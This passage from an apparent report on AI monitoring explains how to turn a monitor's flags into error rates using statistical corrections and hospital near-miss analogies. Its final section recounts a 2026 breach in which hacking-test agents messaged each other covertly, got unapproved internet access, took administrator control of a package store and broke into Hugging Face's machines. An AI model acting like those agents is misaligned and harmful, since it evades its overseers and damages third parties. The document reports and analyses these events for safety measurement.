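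A single figure for sensitivity can also hide large differences between types of fault. Across nine sets of runs, Dubey's monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of loops and 10% of wrong documents. If testers plant 90 loops and 10 wrong documents, the monitor will find 82 of the 100 faults. If they plant 10 loops and 90 wrong documents, it will find 18. Developers should therefore report sensitivity separately for each type of fault.

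Companies that plant faults should also run the monitor on clean copies of the same tasks. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, planted one error, such as a wrong total or date, in each of 100 sets of invented company accounts. One monitor raised alarms on every set, but it also raised them on every clean set, at about the same rate. Without the clean sets, it would have seemed to detect every error. The agent was treating all documents as invoices, which caused around 46 alarms per run and hid any effect of the planted errors. Boston and colleagues knew about this flaw before the test, but a company with a newly assembled agent might not know about a similar one.

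### When planted faults are too easy to find

People who plant faults tend to choose ones they already know about, and a monitor may have learned to recognise those same faults. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) tested this on a live system that used AI agents to produce reports. The system's most troubling failures occurred when an agent turned an internal error into a convincing falsehood. In one case, the system received an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that did not exist.

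Wu studied past incidents and wrote five simple rules to catch such failures. The rules caught all six known examples and raised no alarms on four good reports, but they missed all four examples of new types of falsehood, such as an invented conference acceptance. The known examples show that the rules work as designed, but the new ones are a better guide to how the rules would handle other unfamiliar falsehoods. Four examples are few, but a monitor that caught most new falsehoods would be unlikely to miss all four.

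Even the known examples were a favourable selection. Wu labelled 24 past incidents and found that 16 left nothing in the reports for a reader to notice, for example because a program had silently stopped running. A test that planted only misleading text would have left out the kinds of failure behind two-thirds of these incidents.

Wu then let the monitor's alerts affect the system's quality scores, after first setting the rules for judging the results. This practice, called pre-registration, prevents researchers from choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the data. The monitor raised no alerts in the 12 days observed, so Wu reports its positive predictive value as undefined and does not claim the quiet period as a success. Twelve days without an alert could occur by chance even if the monitor raised one every five days on average.

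Dubey's work gives a more direct comparison between planted and natural faults. In 30 runs without planted faults, the agents failed 11 times. The monitor ranked these failures as no more suspicious than healthy runs, and often less so, with scores between 0.31 and 0.42. In seven of the failures, the agent stopped without giving an answer, and a five-line program that checked for a missing answer caught all seven. Dubey had also set the agents to behave more randomly in these runs without recalibrating the monitor, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the monitor.

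The monitor did better in a later comparison, where it caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of correct runs. Simple checks again did better, together catching 96% of the failures with no false alarms among 63 correct runs. One check recalculated the agent's stated total from the data it had received, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. The same checks caught 93% of failures on new tasks. Developers can write such checks only when they can specify in advance what a correct run must contain, which is easier for adding up prices than for writing a legal summary.

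Developers could make planted faults more realistic by copying natural ones, as the designers of the Leapfrog test did. For example, developers could take errors that users had corrected and reproduce them in artificial sessions without the corrections. The people who build the monitor should not see all the examples beforehand, and testers should repeat the test whenever the agent or monitor changes. The results could help correct the monitor's count of errors in real work, but they would not show how common each type of fault is there, because the testers decide how many of each to plant.

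## From flags to an error rate

To turn a monitor's flags into an error rate, a company needs to know how many of the flags are false and how many errors the monitor missed. Suppose a company's customers run 1,000,000 agent sessions in a month and its monitor flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers read a random sample of 500 flagged sessions and confirm an error in 300. They also read a random sample of 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged sessions and find an error in 2. These figures are enough to work through each method.

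### Estimating the errors nobody flagged

The reviewers confirmed 60% of the flags they checked and found errors in 0.1% of the unflagged sessions they read. If those sessions are typical of their groups, the totals are:

- 10,000 flagged sessions × 300/500 = 6,000 errors
- 990,000 unflagged sessions × 2/2,000 = 990 errors

That makes 6,990 sessions with an error, or 0.70% of the total. The monitor flagged 6,000 of them, so its sensitivity is 6,000 ÷ 6,990, or 86%.

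Statisticians call this a stratified review. Reviewers sample the flagged and unflagged sessions separately, then scale each result up to the size of its group. Each flagged session they read stands for 20 sessions, and each unflagged one stands for 495. Pooling the reviews without scaling them would give 302 errors in 2,500 sessions, a rate of 12%, which is 17 times too high.

The estimate of 990 missed errors is based on only two errors that reviewers found in a sample of 2,000 sessions. In a different sample of that size, they might easily have found none or five. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of missed errors is 0.012% to 0.36%, or roughly 120 to 3,600 errors, so the monitor's sensitivity could be anywhere from 63% to 98%. The number of flagged errors is much more certain, at about 5,600 to 6,400. With both uncertainties included, the estimated share of sessions containing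 an error is 0.60% to 0.96%.

Reading more unflagged sessions would narrow the interval. If the reviewers read 16,000 and found 16 errors, the estimate would still be 990, but the interval would shrink to about 570 to 1,600. Even so, separating flagged from unflagged sessions saves a lot of work, because reviewers who ignored the flags and sampled from all sessions would have to read about 13,000 to match the precision of these 2,500 reviews.

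Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the unflagged group. A reviewer who wrongly sees an error in one of every 1,000 clean sessions would report about two errors in 2,000 unflagged sessions, even if the monitor had missed nothing. A second person should therefore check every error reported in this group, which takes little time when there are only two.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A company that may not read its customers' sessions cannot carry out this review. But it may know its monitor's sensitivity and specificity from another source, such as a test with planted faults, and can use them to correct the flag rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

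true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

It follows from the two ways a session can receive a flag. The monitor flags some of the sessions with errors, according to its sensitivity, and some of the error-free ones, according to its specificity:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction. In the example, 4,000 of the flags were false and about 993,000 sessions were free of errors, so the specificity is 99.597%:

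(0.01 + 0.99597 − 1) ÷ (0.858 + 0.99597 − 1) = 0.0070, or 0.70%

The answer matches the earlier one because the sensitivity and specificity came from the same review. If they come from another source, a small error in the specificity can make the estimate badly wrong. In the table below, the flag rate stays at 1% and the sensitivity at 86%.

| Specificity | Implied error rate | Implied errors in 1,000,000 sessions |
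|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.05% | 10,500 |
| 99.6% | 0.70% | 7,000 |
| 99.3% | 0.35% | 3,500 |
| 99.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 98.9% | −0.12% | −1,200 |

A monitor with 99.0% specificity would flag 10,000 sessions in a million even if the agent never made an error, so 10,000 flags would not be evidence of errors.

Telling a specificity of 99.6% from one of 99.0% takes many labelled sessions. Suppose the company tests its monitor on 500 error-free sessions and gets two false alarms. That result is compatible with a specificity from 98.6% to 99.95%, so the company could not tell whether its agents made no errors or more than 10,000. The stratified review avoids this problem because the reviewers sample from the flagged sessions, which include every false alarm. From their 500 flagged sessions, they can estimate that the specificity is between 99.55% and 99.64%.

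Published studies have run into this limit. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For a set of films, the specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar pairs of items in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier's specificity was 91 out of 94, so false alarms alone could explain any flag rate up to 3.2%, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the flag rate was lower than that. This avoids negative rates, but a zero produced this way only means that there were too few flags to distinguish real cases from false alarms.

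### Correcting the scores of language-model judges

Researchers who use one language model to grade another's answers face the same problem, and have recently begun to adopt the same corrections. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The usual confidence intervals around the judge's raw scores almost never contained the true value, while intervals based on the Rogan-Gladen correction contained it about 95% of the time. The fictional company's raw flag rate would be similarly misleading. With a million sessions, its 95% interval is 0.98% to 1.02%, which is narrow but excludes the best estimate of 0.70%.

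Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a limited number of human labels. For the monitor in the example, their rule would assign about 17 labels to error-free sessions for every label on a session with an error. This is because, when errors are rare, uncertainty about the specificity makes the estimated error rate much less certain than uncertainty about the sensitivity does.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced an alternative, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one, and reports that a growing number of studies apply it to AI evaluation.

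Suppose the company's reviewers read 10,000 sessions drawn at random from the whole million. They find errors in 80 (0.8%), and the monitor had flagged 110 (1.1%). Across all sessions the monitor flagged only 1.0%, so this sample probably contains slightly more trouble than usual. Prediction-powered inference takes the overall flag rate and adds the gap between errors and flags in the sample:

1.0% + (0.8% − 1.1%) = 0.7%

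A later version, PPI++, starts from the reviewers' 0.8% and adjusts it by an amount that depends on how well flags predict errors. For this monitor the weight would be about 0.6:

0.8% + 0.6 × (1.0% − 1.1%) = 0.74%

If the flags had nothing to do with errors, the weight would be zero and the company would keep the reviewers' figure. A poor monitor therefore does little harm to this estimate, but it can make the Rogan-Gladen correction useless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds PPI++ more precise for yes-or-no judgements.

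But prediction-powered inference needs labelled sessions with the same mix of errors as the real ones. Suppose the company instead labels 1,000 artificial sessions, half of them with planted faults. The monitor flags 430 of the 500 faulty sessions and 2 of the 500 clean ones, so it flags 43.2% of sessions when 50% contain an error. Adding the difference of 6.8 percentage points to the real flag rate of 1.0% gives 7.8%, about 11 times too high. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it doesn't need the same mix of errors. Here it would give 0.70%, provided that the monitor performs as well on real sessions as on artificial ones.

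These methods can also test whether a rate is below a limit, the subject of *Noisy but Valid* (2026). With the interval from the stratified review, the company could claim that fewer than 1% of its sessions contain an error, but not that fewer than 0.9% do, even though its best estimate is well below 0.9%.

Comparing two versions of an agent is riskier than measuring one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. Correcting one judge's scores with the same error rates for both models made Gemma appear 33 points worse, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The interval excluded the true difference because the judge was much poorer at grading Gemma's answers, which the shared correction ignored. PPI++ with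 separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

The same could happen when a company updates its agent. Suppose a new version makes as many errors as the old one, but they are harder to spot, and the monitor's sensitivity drops from 86% to 43%. The monitor would flag about 7,000 sessions instead of 10,000. If the company corrected this count with the old sensitivity, it would estimate 3,500 errors and announce that the new version had halved them. The company needs fresh labels for each version to avoid this.

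### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Hospitals sometimes estimate missed cases by comparing two lists that they already have. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals that they catch, mark and release:

total = first count × second count ÷ number on both lists

If the second list is a fair sample of all cases, the share of it that also appears on the first list shows how complete the first list is.

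*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Rolland, Garnier and colleagues, 2021) used this method at a French university hospital. A review of records with relevant diagnosis codes found 460 cases of kidney injury from drugs, and staff had reported 67 cases to France's drug-safety system. Fifty-nine cases were on both lists. The formula gives 460 × 67 ÷ 59 = 522, and a small-sample adjustment lowers the estimate to 521 (interval 480 to 563). The two lists together contained 468 cases, so about 53 were on neither. Staff had reported only 12.9% of the estimated total, even though French law requires health professionals to report harmful drug reactions.

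The calculation works only if both lists use the same definition, cover the same patients and are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Independence is doubtful here. Rolland and colleagues found that the reported patients had longer stays and more often needed intensive care or dialysis. If hospitals also code such severe cases more reliably, the overlap is larger than it would be if the lists were independent, and the true total is above 521.

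A mismatch in definitions can instead make the estimate too high. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) compared a review of 5,375 Dutch patient records with staff reports, complaints and legal claims. The record review found adverse events in 441 patients, and 348 patients were the subject of a report, but only 16 patients had an adverse event that appeared in both. The formula would give 441 × 348 ÷ 16, or about 9,600 harmed patients, more than the study included. Most of the reports were about something other than an adverse event, such as how a doctor had spoken to a family.

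The same formula can be applied to OpenAI's statement, reported by IT Brief UK, that its monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported. Suppose the fictional company's staff reported 60 errors and its monitor flagged all 60. The estimated total would be 6,000 × 60 ÷ 60 = 6,000, which would suggest that the monitor missed nothing, even though the review of unflagged sessions indicated another 990 errors.

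Both results are possible if some errors are more obvious than others. Of the 6,990 errors, 3,000 might be obvious and 3,990 subtle. If the monitor flags all the obvious ones and about three-quarters of the subtle ones, it catches 6,000. If people report only obvious errors, every report will match a flag, no matter how many subtle errors the monitor misses. When both sources are more likely to catch obvious errors, capture-recapture gives a lower bound on the total.

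The formula can also overestimate the total. If a monitor blocks bad actions before users see them, users can't report them, so the two lists will hardly overlap. A company should compare users' reports only with errors on the monitor's list that users could have noticed.

### Errors too rare to find in a sample

When errors are very rare, reviewers may read *n* random sessions and find none. The true rate is then probably below 3/*n*, because at a rate of 3/*n* they would have had only about a 5% chance of finding no errors. This "rule of three" means that if reviewers find no errors in 2,000 sessions, the rate could still be 0.15%, or nearly 1,500 errors in the 990,000 unflagged sessions.

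To show that an error occurs in fewer than one session in a million, reviewers would have to read three million sessions and find none. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 500 years of full-time work. The fictional company had fewer than three million sessions in the month. Even if its reviewers had read all of them and found no errors, the rate in later months could still be three in a million.

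A monitor can read that many sessions, but the company must allow for the errors it misses. If the monitor catches half of the errors of one kind and finds none in a million sessions, the upper bound on their rate is six in a million instead of three. The company can estimate the monitor's sensitivity by planting faults, as long as they resemble the rare errors.

Known incidents are another way to check a search, but there are usually very few of them. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four break-ins that the company already knew about. A search that catches only 40% of such incidents would still find all four about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). This result therefore shows only that the search's sensitivity is above about 40%, at the usual 95% confidence.

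Even this bound holds only if the four incidents are typical of those the search was meant to find. Anthropic reports that all four came from misconfigured cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The search may be much worse at finding incidents with other causes.

### Looking where errors are likely

Reviewers can find more errors by concentrating on risky sessions, such as those in which an agent deleted files or hit an access restriction. Suppose a rough screen marks 50,000 of the 990,000 unflagged sessions as risky. The reviewers read 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the remaining 940,000, and find 18 errors in the first group and none in the second. Each risky session they read represents 50 risky sessions, so they multiply the 18 errors by 50 and estimate 900 missed errors. Without this weighting, 18 errors in 2,000 sessions would give an estimate of about 8,900.

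The company now has 18 missed errors to learn from instead of two, but it has barely lowered its upper limit on the total number missed. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 1,000 ordinary sessions is still consistent with up to 2,800 errors among all 940,000, and finding one error in that sample would have more than doubled the estimate. Concentrating on risky sessions is a good way to discover how agents fail, but a company that wants to rule out a large number of missed errors also needs to read many ordinary sessions.

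Hospital researchers also oversample some groups of patients. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues sampled up to 200 patients who had died and 200 who had gone home from each of 14 hospitals, so nearly half of their sample had died. Dividing the 498 adverse events they found by the 5,375 patients sampled would not give the rate for hospital patients in general, because far fewer of those patients die.

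The weights are simple to calculate when the company sets its sampling rule in advance. If reviewers choose each session based on what they have just found, the usual confidence intervals no longer apply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes that most prediction-powered methods assume a fixed sampling scheme, although newer ones allow sampling to depend on earlier results.

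Another approach is to forecast rare behaviour from requests that have not yet caused it. A request that gets a safe answer today may still get a dangerous one in one attempt out of 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each request in a test set, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to much larger numbers of requests.

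Suppose, for example, that the riskiest 1% of test requests each have at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 0.1% chance. The researchers use the natural logarithm of the probability, which moves a quarter of the way to zero, from −9.2 to −6.9, as the group becomes ten times smaller. If this pattern continues, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%.

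Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the riskiest of up to 90,000 was to elicit that information. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a safeguard is needed, but too rough to publish as an error rate. The forecast also depends heavily on the ten riskiest requests in the sample, and is valid only if users send the same kinds of requests as the testers did. For agents, developers could estimate similar probabilities by replaying sessions from a risky moment, but the same trend may not hold for tasks with hundreds of steps.

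### When errors come in clusters

All the intervals so far assume that one session's errors are unrelated to another's. But a fault in an agent tends to recur in similar circumstances. Suppose the 500 flagged sessions came from 50 customers, ten from each, and each customer uses the agent for one kind of task. If a customer's flags are mostly all real or mostly all false, reading ten of them is not much more informative than reading two.

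Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by:

1 + (sessions per customer − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.5 between sessions from the same customer, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 reviews give only about as much information as 91 independent ones. The interval for the monitor's positive predictive value widens from 56–64% to 50–70%, and the interval for the number of flagged errors widens from 5,600–6,400 to 5,000–7,000.

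A company that doesn't know the correlation can use a cluster bootstrap. A computer draws customers at random from the sample, allowing repeats and keeping each customer's data together, and recalculates the error rate. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results gives the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this with 82 scientific papers, drawing whole papers because pairs of items from the same paper were related.

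Clustering can weaken the bound from the rule of three even more. Suppose the 2,000 unflagged sessions came from 20 large customers and contained no errors. If a fault affects either all of a customer's sessions or none, the reviewers have in effect checked only 20 customers, and up to about 15% of customers could still have it.

Related sessions can also make a monitor look better than it is. If a company improves its monitor using one conversation and tests it on a near-copy, the company will mostly learn that the monitor recognises what it has already seen. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens requests to Uber's customer-facing agents. The paper uses each group of related conversations or variants of the same attack either to improve the system or to test it, never both.

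None of these adjustments can show how the next model will behave, because every session in the month used the same version of the agent. The million sessions are a large sample of customers' tasks, but they include only one model.

### Errors per session, per action or per customer

Hospital researchers have shown how much a rate can change with the denominator. In *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, Kazemi, Fors and colleagues (2010) counted dosing errors that reached newborns in an Iranian hospital, comparing a period when doctors typed their own orders with one when nurses typed them and doctors countersigned.

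| Denominator | Doctors typed orders | Nurses typed orders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications ordered | 12.8% | 7.6% | 0.60 |
| Days on a medication | 14.4% | 8.6% | 0.60 |
| Orders, which could include several medications | 22.7% | 14.5% | 0.64 |
| Patient-days | 24.5% | 15.0% | 0.61 |

The highest rate in each period is about twice the lowest, because one wrong medication makes a whole order or patient-day count as wrong. But the comparison between the periods is nearly the same whichever rate is used, since the average order and the average patient-day involved similar numbers of medications in both periods.

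With agents, the choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between two versions. Suppose the fictional company's sessions average 50 tool calls, and the next version takes on longer tasks that average 100. The share of sessions with an error rises from 0.7% to 1.0%, an increase of more than 40%. If each of those sessions contains one error, the rate per 10,000 tool calls falls from 1.4 to 1.0. A customer starting a session would want to know the first figure. An engineer checking whether the agent has become more careful would learn more from the second.

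Wrong deletions are better divided by deletions than by tool calls, because an agent could lower its rate per tool call by listing files more often. The company should also say how it counts subagents. If an agent starts five subagents and each writes its own transcript, the rate per transcript can fall just because the agent splits its work into more pieces.

### What a published rate should state

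Some companies already report more than a count of flags. Pal and colleagues warn that the share of requests their system blocks is not an error rate. To measure its mistakes, they have a second model judge each sampled request without seeing the system's decision. They then independently check the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, since both models may miss the same bad request.

The system's reported error rates are below 1% for blocking legitimate requests and below 2% for allowing bad ones. The number of bad requests that get through also depends on how common they are. At exactly 1% and 2%, if 1,000 of a million requests are bad, the system allows 20 of them and blocks about 10,000 legitimate ones. If 100,000 are bad, it allows 2,000 and blocks 9,000 legitimate ones.

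Fiedler recommends that anyone who reports scores from a language-model judge state whether and how they corrected the scores, where the labels came from, what the interval covers, and how accurate the judge is. For an agent's error rate, readers also need to know the setting, the agent's version and the denominator. The fictional company could publish the following.

| Item | What the company would state |
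|---|---|
| Error | An action that the request or the rules did not call for, whether or not harm followed |
| Setting | Customer sessions in one month, all with one version of the agent |
| Denominator | 1,000,000 sessions, averaging 50 tool calls |
| Flags | 10,000 sessions |
| Reviews | 300 errors in 500 flagged sessions and 2 in 2,000 unflagged ones, all chosen at random |
| Estimated rate | 0.70% of sessions, from a stratified review |
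| 95% interval | 0.60% to 0.96%, allowing for the choice of sessions but not for clustering or reviewers' mistakes |
| Monitor's sensitivity | 86%, with an interval of 63% to 98% |

If a company has not reviewed any unflagged sessions and has no other good estimate of what its monitor misses, it can still publish the first five rows, but it should describe the 10,000 sessions as flags and leave the error rate blank.

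## Do near misses predict harm?

A company may know that its agents make an error in 0.7% of sessions without knowing how often those errors hurt anyone. Harm is usually too rare to measure directly, so hospitals and AI developers count near misses instead. These counts help them judge safety only if near misses and harm are connected, and safety researchers have argued about that connection since the 1930s.

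### Heinrich's ratio

*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) traces the idea to H. W. Heinrich's 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, which drew on his years of work in the insurance industry. Heinrich estimated that, of every 330 similar accidents involving the same person, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. He concluded that employers should try to prevent all accidents, including the harmless ones.

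The idea later spread to medicine. *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* credits Heinrich's theories for the belief, now common in aviation and nuclear power, that smaller incidents precede every major one. In 2000, Paul Barach and Stephen Small argued for the idea in the *British Medical Journal*, estimating that there are 3 to 300 near misses for every adverse event. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a recent paper on hospital reporting, is still based on the premise that near misses precede serious harm and share its causes.

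This belief combines two claims. One is that the ratio is fixed, so a factory that halves its near misses will also halve its serious injuries. The other, known as the common-cause hypothesis, is that the same weaknesses cause both near misses and serious injuries. The second can be true without the first. For example, a confusing control panel might cause both near misses and deaths, but replacing it might prevent 60% of the near misses and only 20% of the deaths, which would change the ratio.

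### Why the ratio is unreliable

Later researchers found very different ratios. Wright describes a 1976 analysis by Frank Bird of 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies, which found 600 incidents without visible damage for every serious injury. West German records suggested about 70,000 near accidents for every fatal one. Part of the gap exists because deaths are rarer than serious injuries, but the type of work also matters. Railway maintenance workers, for instance, are more likely to have a near miss or be killed than to suffer something in between.

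The ratio can also change over time. According to American figures cited in the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, the injury rate fell by 80% over 40 years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. If 10 of every 1,000 injuries were this severe at the start, about 16 or 17 were by the end. For every 100 of these severe injuries at the start, a safety manager who assumed a fixed ratio would have expected 20 at the end, but there were 33.

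Minor injuries give some indication of how many deaths to expect. Wright cites an analysis of oil-industry statistics in which injuries that kept people off work had a correlation of 0.66 with deaths and accounted for about 43% of the variation in them. Injuries that only led to lighter duties had a correlation of 0.47 and accounted for 22%. Companies defined these injuries differently, which probably weakened both correlations.

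A low count of minor incidents can also be falsely reassuring. Dekker and Pitzer (2015) note in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* that industries which measure safety by the absence of minor incidents are sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents.

### Testing for shared causes

Heinrich's evidence for shared causes was weak. He analysed 50,000 accidents and found similar causes at every level of severity, but he assigned only one cause to each accident and apparently classified them all himself. Later editions left this analysis out, and the 1980 edition rejected its conclusion, noting that electricity caused 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. An employer who studied only the lesser injuries might therefore have spent a lot on preventing lifting injuries and nothing on electrical safety.

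Wright objects that such figures compare types of accident rather than their causes. Poor training could cause both a strained back and an electric shock. To test the hypothesis more directly, she collected 240 incidents from one British railway company and divided them into those that killed or injured someone, those that only damaged property, and near misses. She coded the causes of each incident using a list of 21 factors.

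The three groups differed significantly on only three factors: training, procedures, and errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Wright called this "qualified support" for shared causes. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compared accidents with near misses at one British railway company. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses involving trains that passed a stop signal on Dutch railways.

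But 240 incidents are too few to show that the other 18 factors were equally common in each group. If each group had 80 incidents, and a factor contributed to 20% of near misses and 30% of injuries, a standard test comparing those two groups would miss the difference about two times in three. The three differences that Wright did find may also come from how the incidents were investigated. Investigators usually look harder after a death, so they may find a gap in training that nobody would have looked for after a near miss.

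The case that near misses and harmful errors share causes is stronger when researchers study one narrow kind of error. For example, a doctor who has the wrong chart open makes the same slip whether or not somebody notices in time. A hospital's total of all near misses is much less informative because it mixes potentially fatal slips with less dangerous ones.

### Fifty near misses for every wrong scan

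*Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* (Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues, 2023) compared near misses with errors that reached the patient when clinicians ordered scans involving radiation for the wrong person. In 2019, clinicians in a large health system placed 293,039 orders for scans involving radiation. The retract-and-reorder search found 148 wrong-patient orders that clinicians had corrected. In three other cases, recorded in New York State's mandatory reporting system, staff had given radiation to the wrong patient.

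Three of the 151 known errors (2%) therefore reached the patient, or one for about every 50 near misses. This is better evidence than Heinrich's estimate, because both counts come from the same orders. However, a count of three is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8. The true ratio could be from 17 to 240 near misses for each error that reached a patient.

Both counts may also be wrong. If about a quarter of the retract-and-reorder events were false alarms, as in the telephone checks, there were about 113 near misses, or 38 for each wrong scan. If staff also noticed or reported only half of the wrong scans, there were six, and the ratio falls to 19. Neither count includes orders that a colleague caught hours later, and counting those as near misses would raise the ratio.

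The study covers a single year in a single health system, so it cannot show whether wrong scans become rarer when near misses do. Checking this directly would take a long time. Suppose one health system of this size introduced a safeguard that halved its wrong scans, and a similar one did not. Researchers would need about 65 wrong scans between the two to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and those would take more than 14 years to accumulate. To have the same chance of detecting a halving of near misses, they would need less than four months.

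### When more near misses mean less harm

Near misses are a convenient measure, but they can mislead because a hospital or company can reduce harm either by catching more errors, which raises the number of near misses, or by making fewer, which lowers it. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 errors a month, people or monitors catch 90% of them, and every uncaught error does harm. The table shows what happens if the company changes either the number of errors or the share it catches.

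| | Errors | Share caught | Near misses | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Better catching | 1,000 | 99% | 990 | 10 |
| Worse catching | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| Fewer errors | 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 |

Catching 99% of errors instead of 90% removes nine-tenths of the harm, but near misses rise by 10%. A company that judged its new monitor by the number of near misses might switch the monitor off. When the share of errors caught falls, near misses fall by 11% while harm doubles, and the company might wrongly conclude that safety had improved. Near misses and harm fall together only in the last row, where the agents make fewer errors and the share caught stays the same.

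A near-miss count is therefore suitable for evaluating changes that prevent errors without affecting how people notice them. One example is a new model that remembers instructions better, provided that its mistakes are as easy to spot as the old model's. The limit on open patient records was another reasonable candidate, because hospitals hoped it would prevent clinicians from placing orders in the wrong chart. The count is not suitable for evaluating monitors, confirmation messages or staff training that help people catch more errors, or changes in how much damage an uncaught error does. For example, the count may stay the same if a company lets its agents delete live data instead of copies.

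Measuring the share of errors caught, for example by planting faults, would solve part of the problem, but the estimate has to be precise. If the company counts 900 near misses and knows only that it catches between 87% and 93% of errors, the number of harms could be anywhere from 68 to 134.

Medical researchers sometimes measure a frequent event, called a surrogate outcome, in place of a rare and serious one. Even when the two are linked, reducing the surrogate can fail to reduce the serious outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died more often than those who took a placebo.

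In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate measure must capture a treatment's whole effect on the outcome it stands in for. For near misses, a safeguard would have to affect harm only by changing the number of errors, not the share that people catch or the damage done by the rest. Few safeguards will meet that standard perfectly, so before relying on near-miss counts, a hospital or company should have evidence that near misses and harm fell together after similar changes in the past.

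### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case of near misses before serious harm from agents is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet connection. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many of the agents had misused a shared store of software packages in the preceding weeks to contact one another and the outside world.

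| What agents did | When OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Left each other messages from 12 May and got unapproved internet access by 26 May | An internal team saw examples in late May | The report describes no response |
| Scanned the research network in late June | Automated alert on 27 June | Responders traced the scan to a hacking test and found the message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
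| Gained administrator access to the store on 26 June and overloaded it on 4 July | 5 July, after the store crashed | Took the store offline, blocked the known flaws, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| Reached the internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board | After an alert on 19 July | Stopped the tests and began a wider investigation |
| Broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July | 20 July | Told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July |

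OpenAI staff first saw unapproved messages and internet access about 46 days before the breach, and the June alert came 14 days before it. Better detection alone would not have helped, because the responders who found the message board in June recommended no change. When OpenAI rebuilt the store in July, the leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the crash as a security flaw to repair, and the agents found another way through within days.

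A simple count of incidents could also have missed the growing danger. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model involved. During the run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common.

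OpenAI could have counted one precursor of the agents' misbehavior before the test began, although its importance is clear only in hindsight. This precursor was the number of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 of these among the test's 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had solved.

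The number of harms in this case depends on what counts as one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The incident could count as one harm, 700 or 17,600. It is best counted as one when estimating how often near misses lead to harm, because the agents were copying and helping each other.

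### How often do the same signs lead to nothing?

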